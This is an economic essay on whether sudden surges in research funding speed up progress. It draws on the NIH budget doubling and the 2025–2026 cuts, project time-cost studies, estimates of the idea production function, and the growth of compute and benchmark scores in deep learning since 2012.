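Waymo's early start makes it harder to credit the boom with the first driverless service. Google had spent only $1.1 billion by the end of 2015, and that October it gave a blind man a ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. Without competition from other companies, Alphabet would have had less reason to spend more, but it would probably still have launched some version of the Phoenix service, perhaps one to three years later. Money has had a clearer effect since 2020, when the main tasks became buying cars and opening cities. Google's original budget of about $160 million a year could not have paid for 4,000 robotaxis, so the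 boom probably brought today's large service forward by more years than the first driverless service.

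## Whether sudden funding buys more research or dearer research

Congress doubled the budget of NIH, the world's largest public funder of research, between 1998 and 2003. Unlike the companies that build self-driving cars, NIH publishes its budgets and keeps detailed records of its grants, so economists have been able to use the doubling to study what a sudden rise in research funding buys.

NIH spends over four fifths of its money on scientists at universities, hospitals and other outside institutions. The table uses figures from Sekar and Angert, who adjust for inflation with an index of the cost of staff, supplies and equipment in biomedical research.

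| Fiscal year | Budget, in billions of dollars | In billions of 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 50.2 |
| 2008 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| 2013 | 29.3 | 39.3 |
| 2015 | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 2023 | 47.7 | 49.4 |
| 2026 | 47.5 | 45.1 |

The NIH budget grew by 14% to 16.5% a year for five years, and its buying power rose by 68%. Then the increases almost stopped. By 2015 buying power had fallen 22% from its peak, to between its 2000 and 2001 levels.

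### More grants, then many more applicants

Universities responded to the doubling by building laboratories and hiring many young researchers, who then needed grants of their own. NIH's statistics on research project grants, its main type of grant, show what happened next (figures are rounded).

| Fiscal year | Applications | New grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
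| 2003 | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

The number of new grants rose by less than 40% during the doubling, much less than buying power did, partly because the average grant also became larger. The success rate hardly changed while the money was growing, but it fell by a third in the three years after, mostly because applications increased. Even if NIH had kept awarding 10,400 new grants a year, it would have funded only about 23% of applicants in 2006.

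The number of new grants fell because most NIH grants last several years and NIH has usually paid for them one year at a time. Suppose every grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year. With a budget of 400 units, NIH can start 100 grants a year while paying for 300 older ones. If the budget rises to 500 and stays there, NIH can start 200 grants in the first year, but only 100 in each of the next three because it is still paying for those 200. Even if the number of applicants stays the same, a permanent increase of 25% therefore doubles a scientist's chances of getting a grant for one year and then returns them to their old level for three.

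Young scientists were the most exposed. In 1980, researchers with a PhD received their first major NIH grant at an average age of about 36. By the mid-2000s the average was about 42, so the doubling of the NIH budget had not reversed the rise.

### The case for steady growth

The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen cited this history as a warning when Congress was considering a similar doubling for the physical sciences. They wrote in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the earlier doubling had not produced a "dramatic outpouring of high-quality research" and had made some problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

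Their argument rests on adjustment costs, the costs of changing the size or direction of an activity. A university that expands quickly has to recruit in a hurry, put up buildings and train newcomers. If the money then stops growing, the university is left with half-empty laboratories and researchers who cannot find permanent jobs. Doubling the size of the change probably more than doubles these costs. If the waste in any year is proportional to the square of that year's funding increase, raising the budget by $10 billion at once wastes five times as much as raising it by $2 billion a year for five years.

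Congress could have spent the same money on steady growth instead. From 1999 to 2015 NIH received about $734 billion in 2024 dollars, enough to pay for growth of just under 4% a year above research inflation. On that path, NIH would have had about $58 billion in 2015 instead of $39 billion, and nobody would have built laboratories in the expectation that a short boom would last.

A drawback of the steady path is that most of the money comes later. In 2003 NIH would have had about $36 billion instead of $50 billion, and its budget would not have passed the actual one until 2009. If a discovery is urgent, getting the money early may be worth a good deal of waste. Congress also probably would not have kept up 4% growth for 17 years. Freeman and Van Reenen give strong evidence of the trouble that followed the doubling, but they had no slowly growing NIH to compare it with.

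Congress gave NIH another sudden increase in the 2009 economic stimulus, a one-time addition of over $10 billion, or a third of the agency's regular budget that year. The regular budget lost 12% of its buying power between 2009 and 2013.

### When scientists are scarce

A PhD in biology takes about six years, and most graduates then spend several more as postdoctoral researchers before they run a laboratory. A student who started in 1998 because of the boom would have been ready to apply for a first grant at about the time success rates fell sharply. Until new researchers are trained, laboratories with new money compete for people who already have the skills, which raises their pay.

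How much of the money goes into pay depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If researchers are the only cost, and a funder multiplies its budget by m, the number of researchers is multiplied by

m^(ε/(1 + ε))

where ε is the elasticity of supply. The rest of the budget goes into higher pay. The table shows what a doubling buys.

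| Elasticity of supply | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% |

The elasticity of the supply of researchers is low in the first year or two, when hardly anyone new can finish training, and higher over a decade. The same budget therefore pays for more researchers if it arrives slowly.

The best-known evidence that funding makes research more expensive comes from Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which used US survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers. Most research spending is pay, and Goolsbee found that government research money raised it significantly, above all for people in defense-related work such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Postrel, in *Rerouting the pork barrel*, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little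 to do with defense, got no such raise.

Goolsbee concluded that, because of these raises, the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If a program is estimated to increase research by 15% and that estimate is 50% too high, the true increase is 10%. Companies without government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research of their own. A computer maker, for example, pays more for electrical engineers when the Pentagon is hiring them.

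The NIH doubling does not fit this account very well. Sekar and Angert's two sets of budget figures imply that the prices biomedical researchers paid rose by 3.1% a year from 1996 to 1998, 3.4% a year during the doubling and 4.1% a year in the five years after it. If prices had kept rising at the 1996–1998 rate, they would have been about 2% lower in 2003 and 6% lower in 2008. Some of that difference came from faster inflation across the economy. So most of the extra money bought more staff and equipment, at least judging by this price index.

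One likely reason is that biomedical laboratories depend on students and postdoctoral researchers, many of them from abroad, whom they can hire in large numbers without raising pay much. Experienced scientists with good ideas are much harder to recruit. A price index does not measure how productive the new staff were compared with existing staff, or how much time people spent on failed grant applications.

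### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

A funder in a hurry can also recruit scientists from other topics. NIH does this by inviting applications on subjects it chooses, whereas scientists can propose almost anything for its ordinary grants. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics.

Myers measured how similar each invitation was to a scientist's earlier work and estimated how similarity and money affected the chance of applying. The estimate had to allow for competition, because a large sum attracts many rivals, which deters some scientists. A simple comparison would therefore make scientists look less interested in money than they are.

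Even after this correction, scientists strongly preferred to stay near their own subject. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 1% more expected funding moves a scientist's topic by only about 0.1%. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

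The money was not necessarily wasted. Scientists who won these grants stayed with their new topics, and the targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones. Myers thinks the scientists who applied for them may have been more productive, which could more than make up for the extra cost. But NIH used such invitations on a modest scale and could count on the scientists whose work was already closest to the new topics, while a crash program would have to persuade scientists whose work was much less related to its goal.

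### Papers, patents and drugs

The effect of NIH money on publications looks small. Frederick Sachs, a biophysicist at the University at Buffalo, found no acceleration in American biomedical papers to match the doubling of NIH's budget. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants just above and just below NIH's cutoff for funding, and found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Many of the applicants who missed out found other funding, so the estimate measures only what winning a particular grant adds. The research itself may be worth much more.

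The results for patents are more encouraging. Researchers can't easily tell whether money leads to patents or whether NIH and companies both favor promising fields, but NIH's rules create something close to a lottery. Committees of scientists score the applications in each branch of science, and each institute then funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Whether several of a field's applications land just above or just below the cutoff in a given year is largely luck. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this variation to compare fields that got a little more or less money than expected.

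"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting: Evidence from NIH Funding Rules" found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one patent for every two to three grants. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to study. Companies did not reduce their patenting in other areas to produce them.

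This is good evidence that NIH research is useful to industry, but it doesn't show whether a surge is wasteful. A windfall for one small field doesn't change scientists' pay in general, but doubling the whole budget may raise pay in every field at once, and a comparison between fields would miss that increase. The figure of 2.7 patents therefore applies only to a small increase in funding while the rest of the system stays steady.

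Sampat's *Taking Stock* reviews research on how funding affects drug development, including a study by Margaret Blume-Kohout of 67 groups of diseases from 1975 to 2006. When NIH spent more on a disease, many more drugs for it later entered early human trials, but the study found no reliable effect on the number in late trials. This suggests that funding can start more projects without bringing many more of them close to success, though Blume-Kohout could not rule out that NIH and drug companies were responding to the same opportunities.

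### Whether the critics looked too early

Freeman and Van Reenen wrote roughly five years after the doubling ended, which is very early to judge medical research. The leukemia drug imatinib took 16 years from gene discovery to approval, and at that pace a discovery made with NIH money in 2003 would have led to an approved drug in 2019.

Studies that measure results over a longer period tend to find larger benefits. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined all the significant changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. Increases outside defense led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher productivity in American business.

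Long lags are a good reason to think the doubling was worth more than it first seemed. But steady growth would have had late benefits too, so the lags do not show that the money had to come suddenly. A benefit that takes 16 years may come too late for a crash program, which exists to meet a deadline.

### Drugs that a smaller NIH might have missed

When the second Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH by about 40%, four economists, including Azoulay and Sampat, responded by asking what such a cut would have meant in the past. Their co-author Clancy explains the method in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* They used reviewers' scores to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that a smaller NIH would not have made, then looked for links between those grants and 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller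 NIH* gives the counts.

| Link to a grant that a smaller NIH would have cut | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges money from the grant | 14 | 3% |
| At least a quarter of the research papers the patents cite came from such grants | 65 | 12% |
| A patent cites at least one paper from such a grant | 286 | 51% |

The drugs with a link include imatinib and Truvada, which treats and prevents HIV infection, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may*.

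The 51% figure is easy to misread because patents often cite many papers, and a drug counts if even one of those papers came from a grant that would have been cut. If a drug's patents cite five NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40% chance of coming from such a grant, the chance of at least one link is 92%. Inventors might have managed without that paper, or another funder might have paid for it. The 12% of drugs with many links are a better guide to what a smaller NIH would have put at risk, though most of those might still have been developed, only later.

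The study also found that drugs linked to the lower-ranked grants were no less valuable than the others. Vannevar Bush told Congress in 1963 that if the country poured enough money into research, it would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre". The drug study gives little sign that NIH had reached that point by 2007. Other work that Sampat reviews found that better-scored grants lead to more papers and patents on average, though a reanalysis found the scores much less informative near the cutoff. So returns to extra grants probably diminish, but quite slowly, and the speed of the doubling caused more trouble than its size.

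### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

For 2026 the administration requested $27.9 billion for NIH, which would have left the agency with less buying power than in 1996. Congress instead raised the budget by 1%. Laboratories still suffered a severe shock because the administration had changed how and when the money reached them.

By May 2025 the government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Between February and June, NIH committed $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024. It caught up by the end of September, and its total for the year was similar to the previous year's.

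The number of new grants did not recover. Sekar and Angert report NIH's figures of 10,086 competing grants for 2024 and 6,095 for 2025, 40% fewer on almost the same budget. NIH had begun to commit half of its money for new project grants to awards that it pays in full at the start. This means fewer new grants in the first years but frees money later, since there are fewer old grants to keep paying for. Congress let the policy continue in 2026 but did not let it grow. The drop added to a long decline in the share of applications that NIH funds, which was once 60% and is now 10%. Mike Lauer, who oversaw NIH's outside grants until 2025, discusses the reasons for that decline in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*

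Even a temporary gap in funding does a lot of damage. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants were delayed at renewal. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month, and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut fell on payments to employees, though laboratories with other grants could protect some staff. When a trained researcher leaves, the laboratory has to pay to find and train a replacement once the money returns.

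## How much time extra effort saves

Economists can't use the doubling of the NIH budget to measure how much sooner extra spending achieves a goal, because medical research has no single goal with a date they could check. They have instead studied the cost of finishing individual projects sooner, and the pace of progress in whole countries as their number of researchers grew.

### The price of finishing a project sooner

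Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, collected data on 29 new products. Managers estimated what each project would have cost at a faster or slower pace, and the economists drew a time-cost curve from the answers. Near the minimum duration, the median time-cost elasticity was 1.75, so finishing 1% sooner would have raised the total cost by 1.75%.

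At that rate, a project that takes 40 months and costs $10 million would cost about $12 million if the company finished it in 36 months. Saving that tenth of the time would raise monthly spending by a third.

These answers were hypothetical, since no company developed the same product twice. Managers may also have exaggerated the cost of going faster, because a low figure would suggest that they had been too slow.

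*Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) found similar curves for 20 projects in which companies used American technology to set up factories abroad. Saving time cost more in large projects, in projects run by larger firms, and in projects whose technology had never been used commercially. Most crash programs are large and use new technology, so saving time probably costs them more than it costs a typical company project. *The time-cost tradeoff in research and development* (Graves, 1989) reviewed the available estimates and put the elasticity between 1 and 2.

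### Projects that could have been faster and cheaper

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) reached almost the opposite result in a much larger study, *Time compression (dis)economies*, which covered 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. They estimated that companies could have carried out 88% of the projects both faster and more cheaply, and that finishing a month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million per project. Companies had to choose between saving time and saving money in only 12% of the projects.

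The findings probably clash mainly because the managers in the 1971 study described well-run versions of their projects, with any delay that costs money already removed. Real projects also lose time to poor planning or slow decisions. A company that cuts these delays saves both time and money, much like the air force in Nelson's example that built two prototypes instead of one. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's other results fit this explanation, since companies wasted less time if they were larger, had more experienced managers or worked in politically stable countries.

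Some of the apparent savings may not be real, because trouble makes a project both late and expensive even if hurrying would not have prevented the trouble. Hurried projects may also deliver less. JPT's *Taking a Closer Look at Why Projects Fail* reports that oil and gas projects with aggressive schedules produced less than planned, a loss that doesn't appear in their construction costs.

The oil and gas study is good evidence that many organizations could save time without spending more, for instance by shortening the waits between steps, as vaccine developers did in 2020. But it is weak evidence about what happens when a well-run project gets ten times the money, and building an oil platform is more predictable than research.

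### From cost to time

A funder usually wants to know how much sooner the work will finish with a larger budget. They can work this out from the cost figures, because total cost is effort per year multiplied by the number of years.

If the time-cost elasticity is e at every duration, total cost is proportional to T^(−e), where T is the project's duration. Dividing by T shows that effort is proportional to T^(−(1+e)). The duration is therefore proportional to

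effort^(−1/(1+e))

The elasticity of time to success is 1/(1 + e). Mansfield's median e of 1.75 gives 1/2.75, or 0.36. The table also includes the software equation that Putnam and Thayer describe, in which total effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of development time.

| Source | Time-cost elasticity | Elasticity of time to success | Time saved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
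| Graves, low end | 1 | 0.50 | 29% |
| Mansfield and colleagues, median | 1.75 | 0.36 | 22% |
| Graves, high end | 2 | 0.33 | 21% |
| Software equation | 4 | 0.20 | 13% |

The figure of 0.36 may be too low for a slow-moving project, because Mansfield and colleagues measured the curve near its steepest part. It may be too high for a very large increase in effort, since no amount of money can shorten a project below its minimum duration.

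### The idea production function

Economists who study whole countries use an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

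The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, meaning the same percentage growth takes more and more researchers.

Estimates of φ differ widely. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier studies and found a high value, though still below 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues published figures for the American economy that imply a φ of about −1.4 if λ is 0.75.

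For a crash program with a fixed goal, this disagreement does not matter. Suppose technology has to rise from A₀ to A₁ and the number of researchers stays constant. Moving everything that involves A to one side gives

A^(−φ) dA = δ L^λ dt

Adding up both sides from the start of the program to its end, T years later, gives

(A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / (1 − φ) = δ L^λ T

The left side depends on the goal and on φ, but not on the number of researchers. (This also holds when φ is exactly 1, where the left side becomes the logarithm of A₁/A₀.) T is therefore proportional to L^(−λ) for any value of φ. For a fixed goal, λ is the elasticity of time to success.

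Suppose a field has to double its level of technology and starts out advancing by 10% of its initial level a year. This takes ten years if φ is 0. If φ is −1.4, it takes 17.8 years because each advance slows the next. With ten times as many researchers and a λ of 0.75, the work goes 5.6 times faster in both cases, so the ten years become 1.8 and the 17.8 years become 3.2.

### Estimates of lambda

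*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average λ of about 0.2. By that estimate, doubling research effort would shorten the time to a goal by 13%. The older estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) run from 0.10 to 0.85, and nearly all are below 0.5.

The average is probably too low for a crash program that adds researchers. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured effort by the number of workers. This makes sense if some of the extra money goes to higher pay rather than more researchers. For example, if λ is 0.75 when measured by researchers, but doubling the budget buys only 41% more of them, λ measured by spending is about 0.37.

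Many older studies also counted patents as the output of research. Changes in patent law can alter the number of patents even when research stays the same, which makes the link between effort and output harder to see. Values were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on changes in effort unrelated to how promising the research was.

Recent work on AI often uses a λ of 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of what might happen if AI systems could do research, takes this value from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it rather than estimating it. The paper calculates that 100 times the research effort in a year would produce about 30 times the progress. It also cites work by Charles Jones and John Williams that supports a λ above 0.5.

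A λ below 1 may partly reflect who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the most able people enter research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. They attribute about half of the apparent loss from crowding to this effect. A crash program that has to recruit less able people still suffers the loss.

Nobody has measured λ well from American economic history. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014. It measures technology by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15%.

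If both series grow steadily, these rates determine only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which is about 0.27. Both a λ of 0.75 with a φ of −1.7 and a λ of 0.2 with a φ of 0.3 fit the rates. But a tenfold surge would make research go 5.6 times faster with a λ of 0.75 and only 1.6 times faster with a λ of 0.2.

The actual data are almost this uninformative. Technology and research effort rose together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from φ. Erdil and colleagues' best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

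Estimates for AI research are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages the results for three areas of AI research and gets a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This estimate is probably wrong. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more and better computers. The underlying study also counted only people who published papers in each area, which leaves out help from neighboring fields.

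A value of about 0.5 is a reasonable guess for human researchers, though anything from 0.2 to 0.9 is plausible. Converted to time, the low end of Graves's range for projects is 0.5, which also matches the model by Nunn and colleagues in which four times as many researchers double the speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast AI companies should advance, uses 0.5 in an example where four times the computing power doubles the speed of research.

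### A tenfold surge

The table applies these values to a goal that would take 20 years with normal effort. In one row, serial steps take up a fifth of the normal duration, and a λ of 0.5 applies to the rest.

| Assumption | Speed-up from ten times the effort | Duration, in years | Total cost, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ of 0.75 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| λ of 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Elasticity of 0.36, from Mansfield's median | 2.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
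| λ of 0.5, with a serial share of 0.2 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| λ of 0.2 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Even the lowest estimate saves more than seven years, so a tenfold surge in effort is valuable if the goal is urgent. But the effort needed for a given speedup differs enormously between estimates. To finish in a tenth of the time, a program would need about 22 times the effort if the elasticity, λ, is 0.75, 100 times if it is 0.5, and about 560 times if it is 0.36. If a fifth of the work is serial, no amount of effort would make the program that fast.

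Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly notes that the standard equation doesn't limit how much research people can do at the same time. If λ is constant, every doubling of effort raises the speed by the same percentage. In practice, a growing program probably splits up the most easily divided work first, leaving less and less that it can divide.

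*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which the speed of research rises with the logarithm of effort. Today's elasticity would still be 0.75, but it would fall as effort grew. A tenfold surge would then make research only 2.7 times faster, instead of 5.6 times with a constant elasticity, and a hundredfold surge would make it 4.5 times faster instead of 32. A small increase in effort has nearly the same effect in both versions, so data from small increases are of little use for telling them apart.

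The time saved also depends on when the goal would have been reached without the surge. The 20 years in the table is based on constant effort, but effort in most fields grows. If effort would have risen by 5% a year anyway and λ is 0.75, ordinary work would have reached the goal in about 15 years. A surge that reaches it in 3.6 years then saves around 11 years instead of 16.

How much time Apollo's surge saved depends heavily on the elasticity used. With $1 billion a year, about half of Apollo's average, the program is estimated to have landed in 1977, about eight years later than it did. That estimate assumes the same total cost, which amounts to an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.75, the landing would have come around the start of 1975, a delay of about five and a half years. With 0.36, it would have come in late 1971, a delay of a little over two years.

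### Why the estimates could be wrong

Effort and progress affect each other. Funders prefer goals that already look close, which makes money seem more powerful than it is. Managers add people to troubled projects, which makes extra staff seem useless or harmful. Nobody knows which effect is larger across all research, and the answer may differ between a government choosing among fields and a company rescuing a late product.

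Most of the data also come from gradual growth. American research effort grew by about 5% a year, while funding for Apollo grew fourteenfold in two years. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these equations only against growth of a few percent a year. So the estimates leave out much of the disruption a sudden surge causes. The 1971 project data do cover hurried schedules, but managers only imagined those schedules.

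Another problem is that the samples are mostly successes. Mansfield and colleagues studied products that companies had actually developed. Bloom and colleagues left out fields where they could not match a measure of progress to the research behind it. Fields where decades of heavy spending have not achieved the goal, such as HIV vaccine research, rarely appear in such data.

Leaving out failures hides the cases in which money achieved nothing, but it can also hide time that money saved. Suppose an easy goal takes six years with normal effort and a hard one takes 16, and that a surge halves both. A researcher who looks only at programs that succeeded within ten years will find an average of six years for normal programs, because the hard goal is missing, and 5.5 years for surges, because both goals are included. The surge seems to save six months, although it saved three years on the easy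 goal and eight on the hard one.

Extra effort may also go into a more ambitious result instead of an earlier date. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses how people working with AI agents can take on a greater number of routine problems in the same time. A study that records only completion dates would show no gain in that case.

### A better study

A better study would choose programs by their funding, regardless of how they turned out. Researchers could go through old budgets and list every program that had a stated goal and whose funding at least tripled within three years. This list would include forgotten failures as well as famous successes. D'Souza and colleagues instead listed American missions that were already well known.

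Each surge would need a comparison, ideally a goal that nearly received a surge but lost it for reasons unrelated to the science, such as a close vote or a change of government. Azoulay and colleagues similarly compared fields just above and just below NIH's funding cutoff. For each pair, experts who did not know the outcome would use documents from the time to judge how ready the science was and when ordinary work would have reached the goal. For new programs, they could record these judgments before the money arrived.

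The study would measure effort in inflation-adjusted money and in number of researchers, to separate extra work from higher pay. Programs that never reached their goals would stay in the data as unfinished, with the number of years they had run. Statisticians do the same with patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial.

Suppose similar programs all eventually finish, and their durations typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. Researchers would then need about 40 programs with triple the normal effort and 40 comparison programs to have an 80% chance of telling an elasticity of 0.75 from one of 0.36. With ten times the normal effort, about ten of each would be enough. Unfinished programs and poorly matched pairs would raise these numbers.

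A study that covers many countries and includes company projects might be able to include forty surges. Tenfold surges are much rarer, and programs to compare them with are hard to find, because governments seldom consider such an effort and then leave the goal to ordinary research. Funders could also choose by lottery which of several equally promising small projects get triple the staff. This would give a cleaner estimate than any historical comparison, but only for small projects.

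## Whether the money spent on deep learning after 2012 sped up AI

The resources put into artificial intelligence have grown far more than tenfold since 2012. No government planned this growth and it had no single goal, but the inputs and results are unusually easy to follow.

In deep learning, programmers set up a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, instead of writing rules for a task. A computer then changes the numbers until the network gives good answers on many examples. Researchers had worked on such networks for decades before 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one called AlexNet in an image recognition contest. It got 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it for about six days on two gaming graphics cards that sold for roughly $500 each. Google soon paid $44 million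 for the company the three had formed.

### What went in

Training compute, the number of calculations performed to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Growth at that rate from 2012 to 2025 would multiply it by 1.2 billion. Most of the other growth rates in the table come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

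| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models, 2012–2025 | 5 times |
| Spending on computing | 3.7 times |
| Staff of AI labs since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 | 2.4 times |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23 times |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 2012–2025 | 1.23 times |

NeurIPS received about 1,500 papers in 2012 and over 21,000 in 2025. So the number of people grew quickly, but much more slowly than the computing power they used. The labs probably grew faster than the sector because they hired many people away from universities and other companies.

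That competition raised researchers' pay. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, paid Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016, which seemed remarkable at the time. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. So some of the money went to higher pay instead of more research, as Goolsbee found with defense spending.

Most of the money spent on deep learning after 2012 bought computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are now investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of the year. Most of the five had already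 borrowed or raised outside money, or were considering it.

### What came out

Models reach the top score on most AI tests within a year or two, so few measures cover the whole surge in spending. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines one that covers several years. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

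OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of a few seconds in 2019, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

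The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by at most 10%, but that a systematic error in those human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase in about 2023 and 2024, so progress in those years looks faster than it was.

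The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

The best scores rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and have risen by 14 points a year since. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a computer rewards correct attempts. At the old pace, models would have reached Fable 5's score in about 2029, three years later than they did. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that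 GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166. That score matches the faster trend line's value for late September 2026.

Progress may have sped up more in these tests than in AI as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures, all dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Scores on the fourth, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, rose at a constant rate.

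Test scores also overstate how useful models are at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with the lengths OpenAI and Google measured internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

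Another way to measure progress is by the compute or money needed to reach a fixed score. The training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For recent language models, the price of a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Those price cuts also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' practice of spending more on training to make the finished model cheaper to run.

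### What arrived early and what arrived late

If money sped up AI, the field should have reached its goals earlier than people predicted when spending was much lower. The table's 2016 forecasts are medians from a survey of 352 researchers by the group AI Impacts. The researchers knew about deep learning but answered before most of the money was spent.

| Goal | Forecast made | Expected | Arrived | Difference |
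|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any work a person can do | 1965, by Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer | By 1985 | Not by 2026 | Over 40 years late |
| Beating people at the board game Go | 1997, by Piet Hut, an astrophysicist | About 2100 | 2016 | Over 80 years early |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Late |
| A high-school essay that earns a good grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
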